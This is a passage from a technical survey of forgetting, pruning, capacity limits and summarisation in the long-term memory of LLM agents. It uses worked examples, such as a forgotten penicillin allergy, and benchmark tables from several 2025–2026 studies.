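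*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports a similar decline in a plain store of raw text. Nothing in that store was lost or rewritten, so the decline must have come from competition between records. The model increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, and rarely answered "I don't know". For example, an assistant asked for the user's sister's city might give the accountant's. Memories that rewrote themselves to stay within a budget instead lost facts that had never changed.

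*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) found, in a test with criteria fixed in advance, that the similarity of stored records did not predict when performance would collapse. The result therefore gives developers no level of similarity at which to start deleting records.

These findings are evidence against using age as the main reason to delete records. The harmful records are largely duplicates and outdated versions of facts that the agent still uses, and merging and invalidation address those more directly than deletion by age. An unused record about a café in Lille does little harm because few questions resemble it.

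### The forgetting curve

Many scoring rules borrow a curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed in 1885 for human memory:

R = exp(−t/S)

Here R is how much of the memory remains, t is the time since its last use and S is its strength. R starts at 1 and halves every S × ln 2, or about 0.69S. With a strength of 30 days, R is 0.37 after 30 days and just under 0.05 after 90. Doubling S doubles the time R takes to fall to any given level.

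Using a record resets t to zero and can also raise S, so that the record fades more slowly the next time. In Bhardwaj's system, the strength is

S = max(S_min, α log(1 + a) + βι + γc + δε)

where a is the number of times the agent has accessed the record, ι its importance, c the number of confirmations and ε its emotional salience. The logarithm gives early uses more weight. With Bhardwaj's α of 2, the first access adds 1.39 to the strength and the thirtieth adds 0.07. A record from a source the system distrusts can fade up to three times as fast.

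Bhardwaj simulated 170 facts over 30 days. The last column below follows from the strengths and the system's rule that a record counts as forgotten once R reaches 0.05.

| Use of the fact | Strength S, in hours | Half-life | Forgotten after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 11.28 | 7.8 hours | 34 hours |
| Every three days | 6.67 | 4.6 hours | 20 hours |
| Once | 1.69 | 1.2 hours | 5 hours |

With these settings, the system would forget Ana's move on the day the user mentioned it, and would forget even a fact used daily for a month if the user was then away for two days. Facts used every three days reach the limit long before their next use, yet the simulated ones recovered each time, so the simulation presumably didn't delete facts that reached the limit. The test shows that the formula gives used facts a higher strength than unused ones, as designed, but it doesn't show that an agent answers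 better as a result.

### A score with four parts

Rusu and colleagues add several signals together. For each node, their program computes

score = 0.35 × 2^(−t/90) + 0.25f + 0.20c + 0.20 × 2^(−k/1000)

The first term, recency, depends on t, the number of days since the program last accessed the node. It halves every 90 days, which is the Ebbinghaus curve with a strength of 130 days. The frequency f measures how often the program has accessed the node, and the centrality c measures how many edges the node has, both on a logarithmic scale. The last term depends on k, the number of conversational turns since the node was created, and halves every 1,000 turns. Every 400 turns, the program deletes all nodes that score below 0.10, along with their edges. Rusu and colleagues chose the weights in advance and did not tune them.

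For a node with no frequency or centrality score, only the two decaying terms count. After 180 days and 2,000 turns, both terms have halved twice, so the score is 0.35/4 + 0.20/4 = 0.1375 and the program keeps the node. After 270 days and 3,000 turns, they have halved three times, so the score is 0.069 and the program deletes the node. At this rate of turns per day, the score falls to the 0.10 threshold after about 221 days.

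Frequency and centrality don't decay with age, so any node for which 0.25f + 0.20c is at least 0.10 stays above the threshold forever, provided the scaling of f and c is fixed. Suppose both are logarithms scaled so that a count of 100 gives 1, as in c = log(1 + d)/log(101) for a node with d edges. A node with ten edges then has a centrality of 0.52, which adds 0.104 to its score and is enough to keep it above the threshold even if f is zero.

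| Days since last use | Turns since creation | Score with no uses or edges | Score with ten edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.654 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.275 | 0.379 |
| 180 | 2,000 | 0.138 | 0.241 |
| 270 | 3,000 | 0.069 | 0.173 |
| 900 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.104 |

Under the same scaling, three accesses and one edge are also enough, since they contribute 0.105. Dividing by the largest count in the graph instead would make protection less permanent. If the user's own node grew from 100 edges to 2,000, another node would need 44 edges rather than ten to be safe on centrality alone.

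A threshold like this doesn't limit the graph's size. Suppose an agent adds two nodes per turn, and one node in ten becomes permanent. If the others last about 2,500 turns, their number levels off at around 4,500, but the permanent ones keep increasing by 20,000 every 100,000 turns. Recency alone also keeps every node for about 162 days after its last use, however many turns pass, so a very busy agent could add millions of records before it was allowed to delete any. With Bhardwaj's curve, by contrast, every record that the agent stops using eventually falls below any threshold, though the total still depends on how fast new ones arrive.

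Because the score applies to nodes, the program can delete the edge (Ana, lives in, Lyon) only by deleting Ana or Lyon, both of which probably have many edges and are used often. Outdated facts about the people a user mentions most are therefore among the last to be deleted, although they are the most likely to compete with current facts.

Deleting nodes that have few edges can also remove the only link between other nodes. The hospital where Ana worked may have only two edges, one to Ana and one to Lyon. If the program deletes the hospital, a search can no longer get from Ana to Lyon, even though both nodes remain.

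### One pruning pass

Rusu and colleagues tested their rule by applying it once to the merged graph. They then ran all 500 questions on the graph with and without the deletions.

| | Before pruning | After pruning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 27,021 | 24,368 | −9.8% |
| Edges | 46,538 | 43,978 | −5.5% |
| Size | 440.6 MB | 398.6 MB | −9.5% |
| F1 | 0.292 | 0.293 | +0.001 |
| Judged correctness | 0.300 | 0.284 | −0.016 |

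Judged correctness fell by eight answers. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.8 percentage points (19 fewer correct answers) to a gain of 0.6 (three more). The result is compatible with no harm, but also with the loss of about one in eight of the previously correct answers.

The deleted nodes had between one and two edges on average, compared with 3.4 for the graph as a whole. The program evidently removed the fringe of the graph, as Rusu and colleagues intended. This may also explain why the answers didn't improve, since nodes that few searches reach seldom displace better records from the results.

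The experiment can't show that deleting nodes by score works better than deleting them at random, because it didn't compare the two. Rusu and colleagues say this comparison is the first experiment they would add with a larger budget. As a rough estimate, if each of the 150 correct answers had depended on exactly one node, deleting 9.8% of nodes at random would have lost about 15 answers. The observed loss was eight, but 15 is still inside the interval. Random deletion might also have lost fewer than 15, because many answers can probably be found through more than one node.

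The test also can't show that forgetting limits growth, since the program pruned only once, after the graph was complete. In regular use, it would prune every 400 turns, and the effects could build up. If a person whose node had been deleted was mentioned again, the program would create a new node with a low score and none of the old edges. And if each pass removed the same 10% of what was added, the store would still grow steadily.

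The access counts were also unusual because all the questions came after the pruning. The counts could reflect only activity while the program was building the graph, such as repeated mentions of the same entity. In a working assistant, they would also depend on what the user had asked.

### FadeMem

*FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving, but its store isn't a graph. The store holds text passages and their embeddings in two layers, with room for 1,000 long-term records and 500 short-term ones. It therefore has a fixed capacity as well as a forgetting rule.

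A record's strength v decays from its initial value v₀ as

v = v₀ exp(−λt^β), with λ = 0.1 × exp(−μI)

where t is its age in days and I its importance, which depends on relevance to the recent conversation, frequency of use and recency. A higher importance makes λ smaller, and μ sets how strong that effect is. The exponent β is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer. A record of no importance has a half-life of 11.25 days in the first and 5.02 days in the second. Each access closes part of the gap between the current strength and 1, with less effect when accesses come in quick succession. The program deletes a record when its strength gets too low or when nothing has used it for too long.

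After 30 simulated days, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts, such as the user's preferences and constraints, using 55% of the storage, while Mem0 retained 78.4% using 100%. On LoCoMo, FadeMem again stored 45% fewer records and had an F1 score of 29.43 on multi-hop questions, compared with 28.37 for Mem0.

FadeMem's results don't come from decay alone, because a language model also merges related records and resolves contradictions. Merging ten records into one counts as a 90% saving even if no information is lost. The multi-hop score fell to 13.63 when Wei and colleagues switched off merging, to 22.88 without conflict resolution and to 19.45 without the two layers. They discuss no test in which they switched off only the decay, so its contribution to the saving and the scores is unknown.

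### Scored deletion against chance

*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compares several policies for deleting nodes from a graph, including random deletion. The memory, called MaRS, is a labelled graph of events, facts, people and tasks. Each node has a length in tokens, a privacy rating and a record of its source. When the total length exceeds a budget, the policy chooses which nodes to remove. No policy may remove a node that another node depends on, such as a step that an unfinished task requires.

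The accompanying benchmark, FiFA, simulates groups of 15 agents that socialise, work on projects and handle crises. Alqithami tested six policies with five budgets, from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and ten random seeds each. The results leave out one of the six policies, which relies on summaries. The overall score gives 25% each to coherence and goal completion, 20% to accuracy about people, and 15% each to privacy and cost efficiency.

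| Policy | What it removes first | Overall | Coherence | Goal completion | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any eligible node | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.935 |
| First in, first out | the oldest | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.061 | 0.941 |
| Priority decay | low scores for type, recency and use | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.825 |
| Least recently used | the longest unused | 0.590 | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.887 |
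| Hybrid | stale nodes, then low-value ones, with some summarising | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.069 | 0.730 |

The paper's abstract contradicts this table. It ranks the hybrid policy best, with a score of about 0.911, but the weights and components in the table add up to 0.589 for that policy. With goal completion below 0.08, even perfect scores on every other component would give only 0.77, so the abstract's figure can't come from these results.

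Alqithami attributes the success of random deletion partly to how the benchmark combines its scores. Random deletion takes little computation, and almost every policy scored near 1 on accuracy about people because that measure counts only the statements agents chose to make. Alqithami says the more elaborate policies rank higher when goal completion counts for more and computation counts for less. But random deletion also has the highest goal completion and coherence in the table, so changing those two weights can't put another policy ahead of it.

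Alqithami's other explanation is that policies based on importance may keep old fragments because the agent retrieves them often, even when they contradict newer information. Random deletion sometimes removes these fragments, ending the cycle in which frequent retrieval keeps them in memory.

These results don't make random deletion a good choice for a personal assistant. The agents completed very few of their goals under any policy, the confidence intervals for coherence are wide, and the experiment didn't include an agent that kept everything. The budget's size also made no significant difference, which suggests that the scenarios put little strain on the memory. But the results do show that developers can't assume a carefully designed score will beat random deletion, which makes the missing control in Rusu and colleagues' experiment a more serious weakness.

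### How retrieval protects what it finds

Rusu and colleagues' system records an access for every node in a retrieved part of the graph, whether or not the model used it in the answer. If a search returns 15 nodes and the answer needs only two, the other 13 still get a higher frequency score, and their recency term resets to its full 0.35. A new mention that matches an existing node has the same effect on that node.

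This accidentally protects some facts that nobody asks about. Each question about Ana, for example, may return her birthday along with her city and job, so the birthday survives. Facts about the user may be less protected, because the user has many neighbours and a search that stops at 15 nodes misses most of them. If the program always goes through the neighbours in the same order, the same few gain an access each time and the rest continue to fade, regardless of which facts are useful.

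A developer could count an access only when the model cites the record in its answer. That would stop irrelevant neighbours from accumulating accesses, but it would also remove the accidental protection of facts like the birthday. It would still favour records about topics users asked about in the past.

### Facts that matter only once

Suppose the user also writes on 3 March 2026, "By the way, penicillin gives me a rash." The graph gains a node for penicillin with one edge to the user. Nobody mentions penicillin again, and no search returns the node. Under the scaling used above, the edge contributes 0.03 to the node's score. If the conversation averages about 11 turns a day, the score falls below 0.10 after about 268 days and 2,970 turns, and the program deletes the node at its first pass after 26 November. When the user asks in January what to take for a sinus infection, the assistant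 no longer has a record of the rash and may suggest penicillin.

This record is a candidate for deletion by age, by use and by connections. But its value comes from the harm it could prevent in a situation that hasn't yet arisen, and past use doesn't predict that value.

*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured a closely related failure in the cache where a model keeps its intermediate results for earlier text. This cache is neither a graph nor a long-term store. In each of 100 constructed conversations of 30 rounds, a user made everyday requests and mentioned two important facts in passing, such as an allergy, a medication or an emergency contact. Several existing methods cut the cache to 20% of its size before the user asked about the facts.

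With the full cache, the model recalled 97% of them. With the reduced cache, it recalled 0% or 1%, depending on the method. When the methods had access to the question before choosing what to keep, the model recalled 87% with the best one. Most of the failure therefore came from choosing before the question was known, which any program that prunes a graph must also do.

One method did rank the important facts in the top half of the list, but this didn't help because, after reserving space for the opening and the latest text, it had only about seven of 161 blocks left to fill by rank. Its recall rose to 43% when the cache kept 40% of its size, to 80% when it kept 60%, and to 96.5% when it kept 80%. So a somewhat better score may make no difference when deletion is severe. Rusu and colleagues' mild pruning is safer in this respect but saves much less.

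In 99% of the failures, the model asked the user for the missing fact instead of inventing one. Zhu and colleagues consider this recoverable if the interface makes the gap clear. But in their test, the user asked about the missing fact directly. Someone with an allergy who asks only for a sinus remedy may get an ordinary recommendation, because nothing in the question shows the assistant that the allergy record is missing.

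### Protected records and archives

The simplest remedy is to exempt certain records from deletion. In MaRS, a user can pin an entity to keep it, or set a time after which it expires. MaRS can also reserve part of the budget for each type of memory, so that a burst of trivial events doesn't push out lasting facts about people.

Users are unlikely to pin an allergy they mention in passing, so a model would have to recognise that the record needs protection when it enters the graph. A rule based on node types wouldn't work well with Rusu and colleagues' nine types, because penicillin would probably count as a concept or an artifact, like thousands of nodes that don't need protection. The relation is a better guide, since few edges labelled "allergic to" are safe to delete. Protected records stay in the store permanently, so a model that protected one record in five would undo much of the benefit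 of deletion.

If a program archives low-scoring records instead of deleting them, it doesn't have to identify every important fact in advance. The ordinary search skips the archived records, but a slower search can still find them. The program might search the archive only when the first search finds little, or whenever a question concerns health, money or the law. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making decisions to keep or delete records reversible where possible, because deleting too early can remove context that an assistant needs to personalise its answers safely. MaRS also logs the reason for each removal, so a developer can find out why a fact is missing from the assistant's memory.

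Bhardwaj's design compresses the embeddings of fading records before deleting the records, storing each number in fewer bits. In a test with 929 facts, Bhardwaj compressed half of the embeddings. Searches then returned on average only 68% of the ten records they had returned at full precision. At 3 kilobytes per embedding, compression saved little more than a megabyte, so archiving the complete records would have been better.

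Moving records to an archive leaves fewer competing in the main search, but the total store keeps growing. Archiving also doesn't erase anything, so if the user asks the assistant to forget Ana's address, the program has to delete it from the archive as well, along with any summary that repeats it. For such requests, MaRS follows the links from a record to everything derived from it, then either deletes those derived records or rewrites them without the erased information.

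## Choosing what to keep when space is fixed

Unlike a deletion threshold, a capacity K limits how many records the store can hold. Until the store is full, the program can keep every record, including useless ones. After that, it must delete a record for each one it adds, even if every record in the store is valuable.

A store's capacity and the rate of additions also determine how long records last on average. If an agent adds *a* records per day to a full store of *K* records, the average record stays for *K*/*a* days, which is 50 days for a store of 1,000 records and 20 additions per day. A deletion rule can't change that average, so it can keep some records longer only by deleting others sooner. A record that stays for a year takes up space that about seven average records could have used in turn.

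Designers of computer caches have long had the same problem. When future use is known, the best policy is Belady's rule, which deletes the item whose next use is furthest away. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) applies this rule to the memory in which servers keep models' intermediate results. In one test with little space, the server had to rebuild those results for 31.1% of model calls under Belady's rule, and for 62.9% when it deleted whatever it had used least recently. Deletion is riskier for an agent, which usually can't recover a fact that a user mentioned once, than for a server that can rebuild what it deleted.

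### Four simple rules

Suppose the assistant's store holds only four records. On 2 September it is full, and the program has to make room for (Ana, lives in, Porto). The dates of use below are invented, and the program stored the three March records in the order shown.

| Record | Stored | Last used | Times used | Rule that deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (User, has sister, Ana) | 3 March | 28 August | 5 | oldest |
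| (Ana, lives in, Lyon) | 3 March | 28 August | 6 | – |
| (Ana, works at, hospital) | 3 March | 2 April | 3 | least recently used |
| (Ana from accounting, sent, budget) | 10 May | 12 June | 1 | least often used |

Deleting the oldest record removes the link between "my sister" and Ana, so a search that starts from "my sister" no longer reaches the new fact about Porto. Deleting the least recently used record does little harm here, because the hospital job has probably ended. Deleting the least often used record removes the only evidence of a second Ana, so the program may attach the colleague's next message to the sister.

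If the user asks only about the present, the record about Lyon is the best one to delete. Only random deletion can remove it, with a probability of one in four. The two rules based on use keep it because the user asked about it often and until recently. The rule that deletes the oldest record keeps it only because the program stored the record of the user's sister first.

Deleting the least often used record also tends to remove new records, which have had little time to be used. Once the budget record is gone, Porto has no uses and Lyon has six, so the next addition removes Porto unless someone asks about it first. *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) gives a similar example. A store of three records holds an old and a new location for Sarah, and the location of a lamp. Deleting the least often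 used record removes Sarah's new location, while the other two rules remove the lamp's location.

The choice of rule matters less as the store gets larger. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compares rules for caches that reuse a model's earlier answers. On one set of chat requests, deleting the oldest item did 6.3 percentage points worse than deleting the least often used item when capacity was 10%, and 1.2 points worse when capacity was 30%.

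### Learning the choice by trial and error

A program can also learn what to keep through reinforcement learning, by trying different choices and adjusting to the results. The state s is the information it has when it chooses, here the contents of its memory. The action a is the choice, such as keeping or dropping a record. The reward r is a number the environment returns, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The goal is to maximise the total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

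In Q-learning, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the agent has just answered correctly, the best next action has an estimated value of 4 and γ is 0.95, the target is 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8. An earlier estimate of 4.2 then moves up a little.

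Kim and colleagues used this method for their agent with three stores, described in December 2022. In their simulated room, 64 people put 16 kinds of object in 28 places. Half the time, a person uses the place that ConceptNet gives as most usual for the object. At each of 128 steps, the agent observes one person's object and answers one question. Its short-term store holds a single observation, which the agent can move to episodic memory, move to semantic memory or forget. Moving it to semantic memory removes the owner's name, so a record of Bob's laptop becomes one about laptops.

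The agent learns only where to send new observations. Fixed rules delete the oldest record when episodic memory is full and the weakest when semantic memory is full. To answer a question, the agent uses its latest relevant episodic record or, if it has none, the strongest semantic one. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 128, with the learned agents' capacity split equally between the two long-term stores.

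| What the agent does with observations | Capacity 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores all as episodic | 35.0 | 56.8 | 90.6 | 128.0 |
| Stores all as semantic | 61.6 | 84.2 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Chooses at random | 39.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 | 82.6 |
| Learned, starting empty | 60.4 | 85.3 | 109.1 | 117.9 |
| Learned, starting with ConceptNet facts | 59.2 | 86.8 | 116.5 | 123.8 |

Learning helps most when memory holds 32 records. With less space, storing everything as general knowledge, in semantic records, works about as well. With 64 records, an agent that keeps its latest observations answers every question, and the learned agents do worse because half of their space is reserved for semantic records. The agent that starts with ConceptNet facts has an unusual advantage, since the simulation also uses ConceptNet to set where things are usually found. That agent learned never to add to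 its semantic memory.

### From one room to a maze

In the 2022 simulation, the agent sees everyone in a fixed order, regardless of what it remembers. Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2024), in *Leveraging Knowledge Graph-Based Human-Like Memory Systems*, had the agent walk through connected rooms, so it needed memory both to find its way and to answer questions. They first taught it what to store while a hand-written rule chose its moves, then taught it to move while its storage policy stayed fixed.

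Each episode has 100 steps, with ten questions per step. With 48 records, the agent with both kinds of long-term memory correctly answered an average of 235 of the 1,000 questions, compared with 225 for an episodic-only version, 226 for a semantic-only version and 200 for an agent that kept its last 48 observations. The standard deviations over five runs range from 15 to 97, so the results don't establish that having both kinds of memory helps. With 12 records, the episodic-only version did best, with 194 correct answers against 160 for the agent with both.

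The agents that kept a plain history gave fewer correct answers as the history grew, from 200 with 48 observations to 144 with 192 observations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the longer histories contain irrelevant information. The longer input may also have been harder to learn from, since all these agents trained for the same 200 episodes.

### The RoomKG benchmark

*A Neurosymbolic Benchmark for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in Partially Observable Environments* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) turns the maze into a standard test called RoomKG. It has 49 rooms, 18 fixed objects, 18 moving objects and 36 inner walls that open and close on a schedule. At each step the agent receives five or six triples about its current room, answers a question about where an object is, and moves. It answers 100 questions per episode.

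The main agent uses no learning. It stores each triple with when it was added, when it was last used and how many times it has been used. It has three possible rules for each of its three tasks, which are answering questions, choosing which map records to trust and deleting records. This makes 27 combinations. These are their average scores in the test environment.

| Capacity | Worst combination | Median | Best combination |
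|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 15.5 |
| 128 | 23.8 | 30.6 | 33.2 |
| 512 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 46.5 |

An agent with no long-term memory answers at most two questions. At a capacity of 512, the deletion rule hardly matters because an episode produces only 500 to 600 triples. Doubling that capacity changed no combination's score by more than 0.16. The remaining errors occur mostly because objects moved after the agent last saw them, and no deletion rule can prevent such errors. Kim and colleagues picked the combination with the best training score at each of ten capacities, and eight of the ten deleted the least often used record.

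They also tested an agent that stores triples without dates or counts and deletes at random. It stores repeated sightings of the same fact as one record, so it holds more distinct facts in the same space. It still scored lower than the agent with dates at every capacity from 32 upwards. The agent also has no way to tell which of two locations is newer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random deletion.

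The held-out test environment has the same rooms, walls, objects and movements as the training environment, and the same pool of questions in a different order. A high test score therefore shows that an agent hasn't memorised a sequence of answers, but not that its memory policy would work in a different building.

### Keeping or dropping each triple

*Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability* replaces one part of this agent with a learned policy that decides whether to keep each observed triple in long-term memory or drop it. Fixed rules still choose the answers and the moves, and delete the least recently used record when the store is full.

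The number of triples varies from step to step, which makes ordinary Q-learning awkward. With n triples there are 2ⁿ combinations of decisions, or 64 for six triples and 32 for five, so a network with one output per combination would need a varying number of outputs. Instead, a single small network scores each triple separately, so it works for any number of triples. It first passes information between neighbouring nodes of the graph to produce an embedding for each entity. It then takes the embeddings of the triple's two entities and returns the value of keeping the triple and the value of dropping it. The agent takes the action with the higher value.

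Training needs one more step, because the target for each decision depends on a value from the next observation, and the triples there are different ones. The environment shuffles the triples at every step, and the program pairs them by position. If there are n triples now and n′ at the next step, it forms ℓ = min(n, n′) pairs. For pair j, with memory M now and M′ at the next step, the target is

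y_j = r + γ max Q(M′, j, a′)

and training reduces the average of (Q(M, j, a_j) − y_j)² over the ℓ pairs. With six triples now and five next, one triple gets no update from that comparison.

The two triples in a pair are usually unrelated. For example, a chair's location may be paired with a wall in the next room. The method can still work because the same agent makes every decision and all the decisions share the same reward, so the value of any triple at the next step roughly estimates how well the agent will do from then on. But the signal is noisy, because dropping a useless fact and keeping a vital one get the same credit for a correct answer. The researchers call the pairing practical but not theoretically complete.

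The table gives the average test scores over five runs at a capacity of 128.

| How the agent fills its store | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learned, looking only at the current observation | 38.9 |
| Learned, looking at the long-term store as well | 35.1 |
| Keeps only facts it doesn't already have | 32.0 |
| Keeps everything | 29.7 |
| Keeps each fact with a probability of one half | 22.4 |
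| Transformer trained end to end on the history | 11.8 |
| LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, trained the same way | 7.6 |

The learned policy beats the best fixed rule in this comparison by 7 points. Its lead over the benchmark's best combination, which scored 33.2 at the same capacity, is a little under 6. The result also depends heavily on the type of network. Two more elaborate graph networks, which take account of relations or dates, scored below 14 with the same input, worse than keeping facts at random.

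In one test episode, the best policy kept 224 of 560 triples. It kept 98 of 100 triples giving the agent's own location and 58 of 60 giving an object's location, but only 68 of 400 map links, such as which room lies north of another. If each kept triple becomes a separate record, the fixed rule has to delete 96 records during the episode instead of 432, so locations stay in the store longer.

This policy is close to a simple handwritten rule of keeping all locations and dropping most map links. The paper doesn't test such a rule, so part of the gain may come from the fact that the answer to every benchmark question is a location. A user's questions are far less predictable.

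In the meta-policy study, also by Kim and colleagues, an agent's network learns to pick one of three deletion rules at each step, along with rules for answering and exploring. At a capacity of 512, the agent scored 47.3, compared with 46.3 when the rules were picked at random. Little of this small gain can come from better forgetting, because earlier benchmark results showed that the deletion rule barely matters at that capacity.

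A larger limit of all these experiments is that the environment supplies correct triples with consistent names, so the agents never have to deal with extraction errors or with two people called Ana. In a conversation, a policy may have to choose between keeping a true record and keeping a false one. The agents are also mostly hand-written rules or small trained networks, and the best policy at capacity 128 has 8,339 parameters. Kim and colleagues left out language models because a model's prior knowledge and prompt would make it hard to isolate the effect of memory.

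### TraceRetain

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested a limited-capacity memory with GPT-5-mini, a language model whose parameters stayed fixed. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the agent did household tasks such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. After each task, the program stored a summary of the attempt, its outcome and an embedding of the task. For a new task, it retrieved the five most similar records. The store is a flat memory of past attempts, not a knowledge graph.

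Reddy's system, TraceRetain, has room for 50 records. It scores each record with a weighted sum of features, including whether the recorded attempt succeeded, the record's age, how often it has been used, and how much it duplicates others. It deletes the record with the lowest score. One version uses weights Reddy chose by hand. The other searches for them by trying many sets on 20 tasks and generating new sets from the best ones.

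Reddy first ran the agents on ordinary tasks, then with a deliberately polluted store, in which the program added three failed attempts at the same task after every real record. In the last test, the agents stored records from 100 tasks and used them on 50 new ones. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Memory | 100 tasks, mean of two runs | 200 tasks | 100 tasks, polluted store | 50 new tasks |
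|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 182 | 88 | 39 |
| Unlimited | 97.5 | 192 | 95 | 47 |
| 50 records, deletes the oldest | 96 | 190 | 94 | 48 |
| 50 records, hand-set weights | 97.5 | 190 | 96 | 48 |
| 50 records, searched weights | 96 | 192 | 97 | 49 |

Having a memory clearly helped, but the deletion rule made almost no difference on ordinary tasks. In one run of 100 tasks, the model solved 96 whether records were deleted at random, by least recent use or by a forgetting curve. The tasks are variations on a few patterns, so almost any 50 records probably include a useful example. The model also solved most tasks without any memory, which left little room for improvement.

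In the polluted store, the methods differed in the share of retrieved records that were relevant. Reddy counted a record as relevant if it described a successful attempt at a sufficiently similar task. When the program deleted the oldest records, the relevant share fell from 15.8% to 3.8%. With four new records per task, a store of 50 covers only the last 12 or 13 tasks, and three-quarters of its records are failures. With unlimited memory, the share fell from 20.2% to 12.4%, because the failed attempts have the same task descriptions as the real ones and so look equally similar to the search. With the searched weights, the share hardly changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%.

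Even so, the rules differed by at most three solved tasks, a difference well within chance. Reddy also notes that the test favours TraceRetain, because the added records are all marked as failures and TraceRetain's score takes failure into account. A rule that deleted failures first might have done as well. Reddy advises using the simplest rule that suits the workload and adding a learned one only when the incoming records are demonstrably noisy. This advice is less reassuring for a personal assistant, because losing one fact about an allergy matters more than losing the record of one of many similar attempts to clean an apple.

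### When a deletion proves costly later

A learned policy depends on rewards, and the reward or penalty for a deletion may come long after the decision. If the assistant deletes the record of Ana's hospital job in September, nothing goes wrong until the user asks in December where Ana worked in Lyon. By then the assistant has made hundreds of other decisions, and it has no direct way to tell which decision caused the wrong answer.

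Q-learning passes rewards back one step at a time, but the discount factor γ limits how far they reach. With the γ of 0.95 used in the capacity-128 experiment, a correct answer 50 steps later counts for 8% of an immediate one. With the 0.65 that Kim and colleagues used in 2022, a correct answer ten steps later counts for 1.3%. These values suit episodes of about 100 steps. If an assistant first needs a fact 3,300 turns after storing it, γ would have to be about 0.9998 for the resulting correct answer to count for half as much as an immediate one. The learner would also have to separate the effect of keeping that fact from the effects of thousands of other decisions. In addition, an assistant seldom learns whether its answer was right, whereas RoomKG scores every answer.

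Forgetting can harm an agent's work without causing wrong answers. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) describes coding agents that lost parts of their history during a task, through deletion from the context window rather than from a long-term store. When the program immediately deleted 75% of the history, one agent solved about as many tasks as when the deletion came later, but it got stuck repeating itself in 41 to 60 of its runs. A reward that counted only solved tasks would not penalize this repetition.

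Deletion also removes the evidence needed to judge it. If the program keeps a useless record, the usage counts eventually show that no search returns it. If it deletes a useful one, later searches return something else, and the agent never observes the answer it would have given with the record. *MemCredit* (2026) measures this missing comparison directly for web agents. Let S be a set of other memories and V(S) the result the agent achieves with them. The credit of a memory m is then

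Δ(S) = V(S ∪ {m}) − V(S)

A memory's apparent value depends on which other memories are present. If two memories both contain the fact that Ana worked in Lyon, removing either one changes nothing, so each appears worthless, even though removing both would lose the fact. *MemCredit* therefore compares results across different sets of other memories.

RoomKG would allow a similar test of deletion, since its world develops the same way every time. A researcher could rerun an episode with one deleted record put back and count the extra correct answers. For a working assistant, a developer could replay past questions with and without a record, but only by keeping a copy, with no capacity limit, of everything the assistant has deleted.

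## Replacing many records with summaries and general rules

In abstraction, a language model derives something shorter from several records. This keeps part of their content, whereas deleting the records loses all of it. Abstraction covers four operations.

| Operation | What the model reads | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising an entity | the facts attached to one node | Ana is the user's sister. She moved from Lyon back to Porto in August 2026. |
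| Summarising a group of connected entities | Ana, Lyon, Porto, the hospital and the edges between them | a paragraph on the user's family and where they live |
| Merging similar events into a pattern | ten restaurant visits | The user likes Vietnamese food. |
| Deriving a procedure | logs of several shopping tasks | To find the lowest price, sort by price and check every variant. |

Summaries of entities and groups mostly restate stored facts, so a person can check each sentence against a record. Preferences and procedures are inferred from records, so they can be false even if all of those records are true.

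Hu and colleagues describe a cautious way to combine records, in which a program retrieves the few existing records most similar to a new one and a model decides whether to merge them. Other systems summarise a whole cluster at once, which gives the model more chances to combine things that don't belong together. For procedures, some systems compare successful and failed attempts to find where a rule stops applying, according to the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026).

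### Ten restaurant visits and one preference

Suppose the user mentions these meals in 2026.

| Date | Food | With | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Vietnamese | Leo | Leo chose the place |
| 21 March | Vietnamese | Leo | – |
| 28 March | Vietnamese | Leo | – |
| 10 April | Italian | Rosa | too noisy |
| 25 April | Vietnamese | Leo | – |
| 16 May | Vietnamese | Leo | – |
| 30 May | Italian | nobody | – |
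| 20 June | Vietnamese | Leo | felt ill afterwards |
| 11 July | Vietnamese | Leo | – |
| 8 August | Italian | a colleague | – |

A model could reasonably reduce them to "The user likes Vietnamese food." An assistant choosing a restaurant then reads one sentence instead of ten records. But if the program deletes the visits, the assistant can no longer answer these questions:

- When did I last eat Vietnamese food?
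- How often have Leo and I eaten out this year?
- After which meal did I feel ill?
- Which restaurant did I find too noisy?
- Do I ever eat Vietnamese food without Leo?

The answer to the last question casts doubt on the preference, because all seven Vietnamese meals were with Leo and the user ate Italian food whenever Leo was absent. The preference may be Leo's. A program that had replaced the ten records with the summary couldn't detect this. It also couldn't correct the preference if the user later explained that two of the meals were Thai, because it would need the other eight records to check whether the pattern still held.

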